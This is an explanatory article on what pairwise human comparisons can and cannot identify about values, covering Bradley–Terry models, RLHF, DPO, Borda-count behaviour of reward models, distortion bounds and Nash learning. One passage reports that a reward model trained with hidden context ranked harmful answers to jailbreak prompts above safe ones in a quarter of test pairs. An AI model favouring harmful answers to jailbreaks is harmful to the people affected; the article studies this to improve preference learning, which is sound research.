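# Inferring human values from choices and rankings when evaluators differ: what can and cannot be identified

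## What it means for data to identify someone's values

People reveal something about their values when they choose between options, rank them, score them or simply act. Several fields try to infer values from records of this behaviour. Economists study purchases and journeys, psychologists have modelled paired judgements since the 1920s, and companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare two answers to the same question, then train their systems to produce the kind of answer people picked. In all of these cases, people want different things, answer with different degrees of care, and use rating scales differently, so one person's seven out of ten can mean the same as another's nine.

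An evaluator is any person whose choices, rankings, ratings or actions make up the data. A utility is a number that represents how much an evaluator values an option; machine-learning researchers call it a reward when a computer learns it. How precisely the data can determine these utilities depends only partly on how much data there is.

### Identification and estimation

Suppose a survey asks people which of two policies they prefer. 20% decline to answer, and 60% of the rest pick the first policy. Overall support for the first policy is 48% if everyone who declined prefers the second, and 68% if they all prefer the first. A survey a thousand times larger would estimate both survey percentages more precisely, but the range of 48% to 68% would remain, because a larger sample also includes more people who decline. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*,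 uses missing answers like these to distinguish estimation from identification. Estimation errors arise because a sample is finite, and they shrink as data accumulate, whereas identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction formally in 1949. He imagined an analyst who knows the exact probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can reveal, and asked what that analyst still could not work out. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives a definition general enough to cover the many versions in use. Let φ stand for everything that unlimited data of some kind would reveal, and θ for the quantity of interest. The data identify θ if, given the model's assumptions, each possible φ is consistent with only one value of θ. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if both are consistent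 with the same φ, so that no amount of such data could tell them apart. Often φ rules out some values of θ but leaves a set of possible ones, such as the range from 48% to 68%, and the data then partially identify θ.

Assumptions can shrink that set without any new data. If the analyst assumes that people who decline hold the same mix of views as people who answer, the range narrows to a single figure, 60%. But under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. Manski prefers to report the range, though many researchers disagree. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose worst-case calculations for missing answers in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Both sides still need some assumptions because, as Lewbel points out, identification requires a model even in a randomised experiment, if only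 to rule out problems such as measurement error.

Inferring values has the same problem. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, describes one reviewer of scientific papers who writes 800 words per review and another who writes 400. The first may be more thorough, or may have a lighter teaching load. Even with another thousand reviews from each, we could not tell which explanation is right if their workloads stay the same and nobody records them.

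### Evaluators, options and four targets

The following notation covers most cases. Evaluator i has attributes, such as age, expertise or location, some of which the analyst may observe. Each option a has features, such as price or length, and a utility u_i(a) for the evaluator. The evaluator's choice precision β_i measures how reliably they pick the option with the higher utility. The analyst observes the choices, rankings, ratings or actions that utilities and precision jointly produce, but not the utilities or precision themselves.

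An analyst who sets out to learn people's values from such a record could be after any of four things:

- one person's utilities, which a personalised assistant would need;
- the distribution of utilities across people, which shows how many would gain from an option and how many would lose;
- the average utility of each option in the population;
- differences between attribute groups, for instance whether doctors and patients value a treatment differently.

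The average utility in a population does not determine how utilities are distributed, and that distribution does not determine how groups differ. Suppose two towns are each choosing between a park and a car park, and assume for now that utilities share a common unit. In the first town, everyone values the park 1 unit more than the car park. In the second, half the residents value it 5 units more and the other half 3 units less. The average difference is 1 in both towns, but choosing the park would leave half the second town's residents worse off than choosing the car park. If the park's supporters in the second town are exactly the residents under forty, the average difference in utility between the park and the car park is 8 units higher for that age group than for older residents. If support is unrelated to age, the two age groups have the same average, yet the distribution of utilities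 across the whole town is the same in both cases.

So the four targets require different data. To identify one person's utilities, the analyst needs answers that can be traced to that person. To identify group differences, the analyst needs a record of the group attribute alongside the answers. A single comparison from each anonymous evaluator does not in general identify even the average, which also presupposes a unit of utility that means the same for everyone. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard choosing the target, ahead of fitting a richer model, as the central statistical challenge when evaluators differ.

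### One evaluator with unlimited choices

The most favourable case is a single evaluator who faces the same pairs of options again and again, without tiring or remembering earlier answers. The usual model for such choices carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929 to measure playing strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model, evaluator i picks a over b with probability

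p = σ(β_i(u_i(a) − u_i(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as the gap or the precision grows. Unlimited repetition reveals p exactly, so the analyst can run the formula backwards. Write z for β_i(u_i(a) − u_i(b)). Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − p = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). Dividing the first by the second gives odds of e^z, and taking the logarithm gives

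log(p/(1 − p)) = β_i(u_i(a) − u_i(b)).

The analyst knows the left-hand side, so the right-hand side is all the analyst can learn about the evaluator from choices between a and b. Two things are missing from it.

First, choices cannot identify the zero point of the utilities, because adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences between them, and hence the choices, unchanged. The common remedies are to make the utilities sum to zero or to set one option's utility to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). These are conventions and do not show whether the evaluator likes the options or merely dislikes some less than others.

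The second is the scale. An evaluator who picks option a 73% of the time has odds of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and log odds of about 1. A utility gap of 10 multiplied by a precision of 0.1 gives log odds of 1, and so does a gap of 0.5 multiplied by a precision of 2. The first describes someone who cares a lot about the outcome but answers carelessly, and the second describes someone who barely minds but answers with care. A million more choices would bring the estimate closer to 73.1% but would not help distinguish between these two people.

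The same problem arises in Louis Thurstone's older model, from 1927, which gives each option a normally distributed utility with its own mean and standard deviation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Bradley–Terry models avoid the problem in practice only because analysts fix the size of the noise in advance, which amounts to setting β to 1. To recover both the means and the standard deviations, Fang, Han and colleagues supplement the choices with labels that record whether each option clears two fixed thresholds of quality.

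Choices can still identify the ratio between two utility gaps. Suppose the evaluator also picks b over a third option, c, 62% of the time, which gives log odds of about 0.5. The gap between a and b is then twice the gap between b and c, whatever the precision, because β_i cancels when one log odds is divided by the other. That ratio can settle some decisions, such as whether this evaluator should take b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Relative to b, the toss offers a gain of 1 or a loss of 0.5, so it is better if the evaluator judges gambles by their average utility.

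The model also predicts that the log odds of a over c are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a choice rate of 82%. If the evaluator picks a over c only 60% of the time, no utilities fit, and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for that person. With ten options, the model has to reproduce 45 choice probabilities, one for each pair, from nine free numbers. Choice data can therefore show that the model is false, but they can't determine the scale even if the model is true.

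The evaluator's mistakes reveal the ratio of the gaps in value between options. If an evaluator always picked a over b and b over c, the analyst would learn the order but nothing about the size of the gaps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for comparisons between whole sequences of actions, where noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones. The paper adds that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if the evaluator picks a over b 73.1% of the time and b over c 98.2% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the second gap is 4 times the first. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with constant variance, the same rates imply a ratio of about 3.4.

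In practice, the comparisons must also connect, and the evaluator's precision must be above zero. If an evaluator compares poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the scores in each group have their own arbitrary zero point, and no number of such choices can show whether the evaluator prefers the best poem to the worst recipe. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, notes that this limitation also applies to training language models, where almost every item is unique and only comparisons among similar items tie the scores together. At zero precision, the evaluator chooses at random whatever the options are, so the choices don't reveal even the order of the options, just as they don't for an evaluator who is indifferent between them all. A value drawn at random would almost surely miss these two exceptions. A quantity is called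 generically identified when the data determine it everywhere except on such a set of measure zero.

Whether the missing starting point and scale matter depends on how the result will be used. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless when every utility function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Choosing the best option for this one evaluator requires neither the starting point nor the scale. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes the corresponding point about an AI system that learns from comparisons of whole courses of action. If the evaluator sees everything relevant, unlimited comparisons determine the best way to act even when they don't determine the reward function. The scale matters when there is a second evaluator. If that person picks b over a with log odds of 2, they may care twice as much as the first evaluator or answer twice as consistently, and any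 compromise between the two depends on which it is.

### How AI developers use comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model using human comparisons. People see a prompt x and two responses, and pick one response. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a single score r(x, y), to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under Bradley–Terry with β = 1. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs the score. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

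Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same penalised objective. If τ is the weight on the penalty, the ideal trained model's probability for each response is the earlier model's probability times e^(r(x, y)/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives τ times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a constant for the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, so the constant cancels, and developers can fit the comparisons by adjusting the language model's own probabilities. DPO therefore still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and leaves the same things undetermined.

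Neither formula has a subscript i. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model assumes all evaluators share one preference mechanism, and the form of the data encourages this assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a typical record as a context, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no entry for the evaluator. Even unlimited records of this kind show only how often one response is preferred to another, among the pairs that somebody compared. Developers also generally want one system for all users, so they want one score to train it on. When several people judge the same pair and disagree, standard practice keeps only the majority label, according to Fang and colleagues' work on reward variance.

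*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful systems, but that the reward it learns is only partially identified and depends on how the method combines people's answers. If we assume everyone shares one utility function, a 73% choice rate for one response can only mean that it is moderately better than the other. But the same rate would appear if 73% of people were certain that the first response was better and the other 27% were just as certain that the second was.

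## One comparison from each anonymous evaluator

RLHF data are usually sparse, consisting of single choices from many evaluators picked more or less at random. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating these choices as samples of one population-wide preference. Even people who return rarely judge the same pair twice. On the website LM Arena, visitors type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026).

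For two options a and b, let L be u(a) − u(b), the amount by which an evaluator values a above b. L varies from person to person. To make the analyst's task easier, suppose that all evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same known precision β, and that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. An evaluator then picks a with probability σ(βL). With one choice from each of infinitely many evaluators, the analyst learns the proportion of choices that go to a. This win rate equals E[σ(βL)], where E is the average over the population, which is a different quantity from the average utility difference, E[L].

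### Two populations with the same win rate

Let β = 1. In population one, 40% of evaluators have L = +3 and pick *a* 95.3% of the time, while the other 60% have L = −1 and pick it 26.9% of the time. The win rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.269 ≈ 0.542. In population two, 72.4% have L = +1 and 27.6% have L = −3, so the win rate is 0.724 × 0.731 + 0.276 × 0.047 ≈ 0.542. A third population, in which everyone has L = +0.17, also has a win rate of about 0.542.

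| Population | Win rate of a | Share who value a more | Average L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: 40% at +3, 60% at −1 | 54.2% | 40% | +0.60 |
| Two: 72.4% at +1, 27.6% at −3 | 54.2% | 72.4% | −0.10 |
| Three: everyone at +0.17 | 54.2% | 100% | +0.17 |

Option a has the higher average utility in population one and the lower in population two, but no number of single anonymous choices can show which population made them. The data don't identify the majority's preference either. Most people in population one prefer b, and a wins 54.2% of the choices only because a's supporters make fewer mistakes than b's.

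The averages differ because σ is curved. An evaluator with L = +3 picks a with a probability 45 percentage points above 50%, and one with L = +1 with a probability 23 points above. The win rate gives the stronger preference about twice the weight of the weaker one, whereas the average of L gives it three times the weight. The curve is almost flat at the extremes, so doubling L from 7 to 14 raises the probability of picking a by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles that person's contribution to the average of L.

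Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a more familiar case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Nine in ten evaluators prefer the second of two responses by 0.5 units, while the tenth finds it offensive and values it 10.5 units less than the first. The second response wins 56% of the choices, even though its average value is 0.6 units lower. The offended evaluators can only vote against it every time, and they would do the same if they disliked it half as much.

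If the probability of picking option a were linear in L, say 1/2 + cL, the win rate would be 1/2 + cE[L], and anyone who knew c could calculate the average of L from it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this point in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They refer to an older voting model in which people vote for an option with probability equal to its utility, so the vote totals estimate total utility. The Bradley–Terry curve is not linear, so the win rate does not determine the average of L in that model.

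### Why no method recovers the average

The populations in the table produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this result for evaluators who never make mistakes, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved one for Bradley–Terry evaluators in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Even if the analyst knows every win rate exactly, any method's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true average for some population with just two equally common evaluator types.

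Their proof compares two populations in which a wins exactly one third of the choices. In the first, everyone values b above a by log 2, or about 0.69. In the second, half the evaluators value b above a by log κ, for some large number κ, and the other half by log((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)), which is close to −0.69. The first half almost never pick a and the second half pick it about two thirds of the time, so a's overall share is still one third, and this holds exactly for every κ. However, the average advantage of b is 3.1 units at κ = 1,000 and 6.6 at κ = 1,000,000, and it grows without limit as κ increases. A method that receives only a's share as input must return some estimate, and a large enough κ makes that estimate wrong by any margin.

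Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous choice curve. Their Proposition 5.1 states that, with at least two options and two evaluator types, the ranking of options by average utility is not learnable without information about the evaluators. A ranking counts as learnable if some method beats random guessing by a fixed margin for every population. The number of comparisons the method needs may depend on the options' average utilities but not on how individuals vary around them.

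One of their proofs dilutes the population with indifferent evaluators. It takes any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds indifferent newcomers until the original evaluators make up 1% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, because the original evaluators' utilities are 100 times larger but get 1% of the weight. But 99% of the choices are now coin tosses, so every win rate lies between 49.5% and 50.5%. Larger multipliers, with more newcomers to match, bring the win rates arbitrarily close to 50%. No method can therefore work with a fixed number of comparisons, because it would have to work on pure coin tosses. If a method outputs "a is better" 60% of the time on coin tosses, it outputs "b is better" only about 40% of the time on heavily diluted populations where b is better, which is worse than chance.

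Dilution alone does not quite prove non-identification. After any finite amount of dilution, the win rate may still differ slightly from 50%, and unlimited data would reveal the difference. Exact matches, such as Procaccia and colleagues' pair, do prove it because they leave no difference to reveal.

We also cannot tell from single anonymous choices how much people disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a total loss over such records can consistently estimate the variance of L. These methods include maximum likelihood and most of machine learning. They fail because, with one choice per record, the expected loss depends on the population only through the win rates, and populations one and three have the same win rate but very different variances. One remedy is to link two choices by the same person in each record, which lets Shirali and colleagues estimate the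 variance approximately.

Comparing more options gives more win rates, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on mixtures of ranking models achieves identification with enough options. But adding options does not always help. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a small minority values one special option at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special option at 0 and all others at some tiny amount. If the minority is the right size, every pair of options splits 50–50, however many options there are. At β = 5, the special option has about two and a half times the average utility of any other, but the data do not show which option it is.

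### What the choices do identify

The win rates themselves remain identified, for every pair that evaluators compare. Pukdee and colleagues call the whole collection of them the conditional preference distribution. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, it is

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

where P(x, y, y′) is the share of all records in which the prompt is x, y is the preferred response and y′ is the rejected one. The division removes the effect of how often developers showed the pair. If y beats y′ in 0.3% of all records and loses to it in 0.1%, ω is 75%, and it would still be 75% if the pair had come up ten times as often. The definition does not refer to utilities, so it applies whatever process produced the choices.

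Pukdee and colleagues show that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces these win rates exactly when the odds of y over y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. As with a single evaluator, the odds of a over c must then equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. A mixture of evaluators who each follow the Bradley–Terry model usually violates this condition. Suppose that, with β = 1, half the evaluators value a 3 units above both b and c, and the other half value a and b equally, 3 units above c. Then a beats b, and b beats c, 72.6% of the time each. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches those two rates predicts that a beats c 87.6% of the time, but the actual rate is 95.3%.

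Anonymous data can therefore sometimes rule out a single Bradley–Terry utility function, but they don't show why it fails. The same three win rates would appear if everyone agreed that a, b and c were spaced one unit apart in utility, and picked the better option with a probability of 50% plus 22.6 percentage points per unit of difference.

A good fit does not show that people agree, either. With only two options, some score difference always fits. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores fit perfectly whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer who labels one model's outputs "preferred" and a weaker model's outputs "rejected" would get such data without consulting any evaluators,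 and the scores would describe the two models.

When no scores fit exactly, training settles on the ones whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by distorting a set of Bradley–Terry win rates in a way that left the closest scores unchanged. With 131,072 simulated comparisons, training approached the same scores on the original and distorted data. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the distorted data, and more comparisons could not remove all of the second error.

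### Bounds on the average

The impossibility proofs allow some evaluators to have extremely strong preferences. If the analyst can put a limit on L, the win rate narrows down the average. Suppose L lies between −1 and 1 for everyone, β = 5, and the vote splits 50–50. An evaluator at either limit then picks their favourite 99.3% of the time.

Plotting the choice probability σ(5L) against L gives an S-shaped curve, and each evaluator is a point on it. A population's average L and its win rate are weighted averages of its evaluators' coordinates, so together they give a point in the curve's convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around the curve. Every point in that region also corresponds to some population. The data fix the win rate at 50%, so the possible averages are the L values of the points in the region at that height.

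The right-hand end of that line gives the largest possible average. There the edge of the region is a straight segment that starts at the top of the curve, where L = 1, and runs down to touch the lower part of the curve at a tangent. If t is the value of L at that point, the slope of the curve at t must equal the slope of the segment:

5σ(5t)(1 − σ(5t)) = (σ(5) − σ(5t)) / (1 − t).

The solution is t ≈ −0.352, where evaluators choose a with probability 14.7%. For a win rate of 50%, the share q of evaluators at +1 must satisfy 0.993q + 0.147(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 41.7%. The other 58.3% are at −0.352, and the average is 0.417 − 0.583 × 0.352 ≈ +0.21. Reversing the signs, so that 41.7% are at −1 and 58.3% are at +0.352, gives an average of −0.21. A tied vote is therefore consistent with any average difference from about −0.21 to +0.21.

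The same figure follows from a general construction by Aiyer and Shao. They take the curve that converts choice probabilities back into utility differences, (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), and find the straight line that stays closest to it. The largest gap between the two, 0.21 at β = 5, is the average utility difference that a population can have in either direction without changing the win rate.

Other win rates between about 15% and 85% give ranges of the same width. A 60% vote for *a* is consistent with averages from −0.05 to +0.37, so it doesn't show which option is better on average. Under these assumptions, we can be sure that *a* has the higher average only if it gets more than 63.3% of the vote.

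The range of possible averages is wider when evaluators make fewer mistakes. At β = 1 the curve is nearly straight between −1 and 1, so a tied vote puts the average within about 0.02 of zero. As β grows, the bounds for a tied vote approach −0.5 and +0.5, because half the population could care as much as the limit on L allows while the other half is nearly indifferent. The analyst has to get both β and the limit on L from elsewhere, since the choices identify neither.

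An assumption about the shape of disagreement can determine the sign of the average without any limit on L. Aiyer and Shao mention work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) on recovering average utility under symmetry assumptions. In the simplest case, L is spread evenly around its average m, so each evaluator at m + d has a counterpart at m − d. Their probabilities of picking a add up to more than 1 exactly when m is positive, so a win rate above 50% means that a has the higher average utility. The size of the advantage remains unknown. With β = 1, a win rate of 54.2% fits a population in which everyone is at +0.17, but also one split equally between +3.86 and −2.14, whose average is +0.86. Symmetry is a risky assumption when an option does serious harm to a few people. An analyst who relied on it would choose a response that nine in ten evaluators slightly prefer and the tenth finds offensive.

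## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers usually fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's choices, although those choices don't determine average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores instead rank responses by their probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. That probability is a rescaled Borda count, a long-established voting rule.

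### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently, choosing response b with probability m(b), and collects unlimited choices. Let p(a, b) be the rate at which a beats b across the whole population, and count a response as winning half its comparisons with itself. The Borda count of a is then

B(a) = Σ_b m(b) p(a, b).

Training picks the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable. If a won more often overall than its score predicted, a slightly higher r(a) would fit better. At the best fit, the predicted and actual averages therefore agree for every response:

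Σ_b m(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = B(a).

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response a, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong, as long as the average prediction for each response is right.

When evaluators never make mistakes, the Borda count is also the response's average percentile in their rankings. Percentiles don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the evaluators value each option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other half value it at zero. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best, but its Borda count is 55%, the same as option 0.45's, because half the evaluators put it at the bottom. The learned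 scores closely followed the Borda counts.

The same paper identifies one condition under which the Borda ranking does match average utility. The condition concerns how far each evaluator's utility for an option departs from the average for that option. If these departures are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, and some of the differences between them are close to zero, then win rates depend only on the gap in average utility. The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others.

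Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO, where ranking responses by how much training multiplied their probability, rather than by their final probability, gives the Borda order. Both versions assume that every response can have its own score and that evaluators compare every pair. A real reward model computes all its scores with one neural network and is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so its ranking need not follow the Borda count exactly.

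The link with voting also gives a reason to doubt that evaluators answer truthfully. Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. Evaluators who understand how developers use their choices have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

### How the choice of responses changes the winner

The Borda count depends on m, the developer's sampling probabilities, whereas average utility does not. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common evaluator types have these utilities:

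| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| b | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

With β = 1, b beats a in 50.2% of their comparisons. But a beats c 57.5% of the time and b beats c only 52.0% of the time, so a gains on b as c appears more often. If c makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the rest are split equally between a and b, b gets the highest score, but if c's share rises to 4%, a does. The switch happens at about 3.7%, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

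The winner also depends on how carefully people answer. If the developer samples all three responses equally, a wins at β = 1 but b wins at β = 0.5, even though nobody's values have changed.

In another of their examples, a third of evaluators want long summaries (with utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for short, medium and long), a third want short ones (4, 1 and 0), and a third mildly prefer medium length (0, 1 and 0). Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons with either one because two of the three groups prefer them each time. DPO would therefore rank the medium summary first.

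Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, and inferred each group's utilities from how often its members gave each answer. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" highest. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in the imagined comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The example uses real frequencies but doesn't test a trained system, since respondents were describing their own plans and never compared the answers.

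Sampling answers unequally could change the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 Pew questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. Most rankings were stable, but a developer with only anonymous comparisons can't tell which questions are fragile. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about LM Arena, which ranks AI models with a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

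### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Disagreement between people is one case of it. An evaluator's income is hidden context if it determines whether advice about student grants is useful. The instructions evaluators received and random lapses of attention are also hidden context.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Evaluators had picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained a reward model on both halves without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison. They then tested it on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25%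 of pairs. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 4%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible utilities in place of a single score. In one version, the utility of response a follows a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a, and the model predicts that a beats b with probability

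Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted spreads show how much of the variation in utility comes from the responses and how much from hidden context. In this version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

The spreads can also make a system more cautious. A second version of the method estimates a probability for each of several utility levels. With responses scored by the bottom 1% of that distribution, the model rated the harmful response higher for only 13% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

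In general, anonymous choices don't identify the variance of people's preferences, so these estimates depend on assumptions. The formula above treats the utilities of a and b as independent normal draws, so a response with a large spread has win rates closer to 50% against every other response. Careless answers to questions about that response would have the same effect, and the method deliberately counts carelessness as hidden context. It can therefore show a developer where a single score fits badly, but not whether evaluators disagree or are unsure.

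### Distortion: how much average utility is lost

A wrong ranking matters little if the options are almost equally good, so Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility is lost. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

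Average utility is a natural target partly because each person's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a rule scores each response using only people's utilities for that response, and its ranking of responses must not change when a constant is added to all of one person's utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, maximising the utility of the worst-off person. The sum still needs a common unit of utility, which the result doesn't provide.

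The distortion ratio depends on the zero point. Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. Adding 1 to every utility would leave everyone's choice probabilities the same, but all utilities would then lie between 1 and 2, so no ratio could exceed 2. The bounds are therefore informative only when 0 is a meaningful minimum.

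With one comparison per evaluator and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. The proof uses the population from the previous section in which every pair splits 50–50, so the choices don't show which option is best. If the minority that values only the special option, at 1, has population share q, and the majority values every other option at h, the votes tie when

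q(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q)(σ(βh) − 1/2).

For tiny h, the last bracket is about βh/4. The special option has average utility q and every other option has (1 − q)h, so the ratio of the first to the second is (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which simplifies to D.

RLHF does worse than this in some populations. If nothing limits how far training can move the language model, RLHF produces the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then above D when there are three or more options, but at most D², which is about 6.4 at β = 5. The upper bound assumes that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from one distribution.

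In practice, developers limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour, and the losses can then grow exponentially with β. The following example, with β = 5, uses the construction from Gölz and colleagues' proof. Suppose 97% of evaluators value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. The developer shows c 150 times as often as either a or b, so the scores of a and b depend mostly on how often they beat c. Since b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, b scores higher than a. But a wins 71% of direct comparisons with b, and its average utility is 0.19 against 0.03. If the language model almost never produced c before training, the limit prevents it from switching to c, and it learns to produce b rather than a.

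This example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that Oko and colleagues have since studied the case where both responses come independently from the model's earlier behaviour. If developers also cap extreme rewards, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β. The exponential losses therefore depend on how developers collect comparisons and use the scores, and are not inherent in fitting a single reward model.

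### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't use scores. It treats the win rates as payoffs in a two-player game in which each player picks a response, possibly at random. The language model learns an equilibrium strategy, a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. In one of the paper's examples, three groups of nearly equal size each prefer a different response. The equilibrium produces each response about a third of the time, whereas a reward model would favour only one.

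The distortion of this method is at most D, the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per evaluator. The proof replaces the S-shaped choice curve with straight lines. If an evaluator has utilities x and y for two responses, both between 0 and 1, then the probability of picking the first satisfies

σ(β(x − y)) − 1/2 ≤ β(x/4 − ky), where k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The right-hand side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over evaluators and random responses. Let U be the average utility of the equilibrium mix and U* that of the best permitted mix. The equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons with the best mix, so U/4 − kU* cannot be negative. So U*/U is at most 1/(4k), which equals D.

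| Method | Assumptions about sampling and training | Distortion at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per evaluator, many options | At least 2.53 |
| RLHF | Independent draws, no limit on movement | Above 2.53, at most 6.4 |
| RLHF | Independent draws, limited movement | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF | Responses in a pair drawn together, limited movement | No upper bound |
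| Nash learning | Any sampling that covers every pair, any limit on movement | At most 2.53 |

Brodkey and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect the groups within it. Their method still needs only one comparison per person, but it also uses their membership in known groups, which may overlap. It learns a mix of responses for each group and blends the mixes for people who belong to several. With enough data, the bound D holds for every group at once, relative to the best single mix for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the limit on movement permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If membership carries no information about values, D remains the best possible guarantee.

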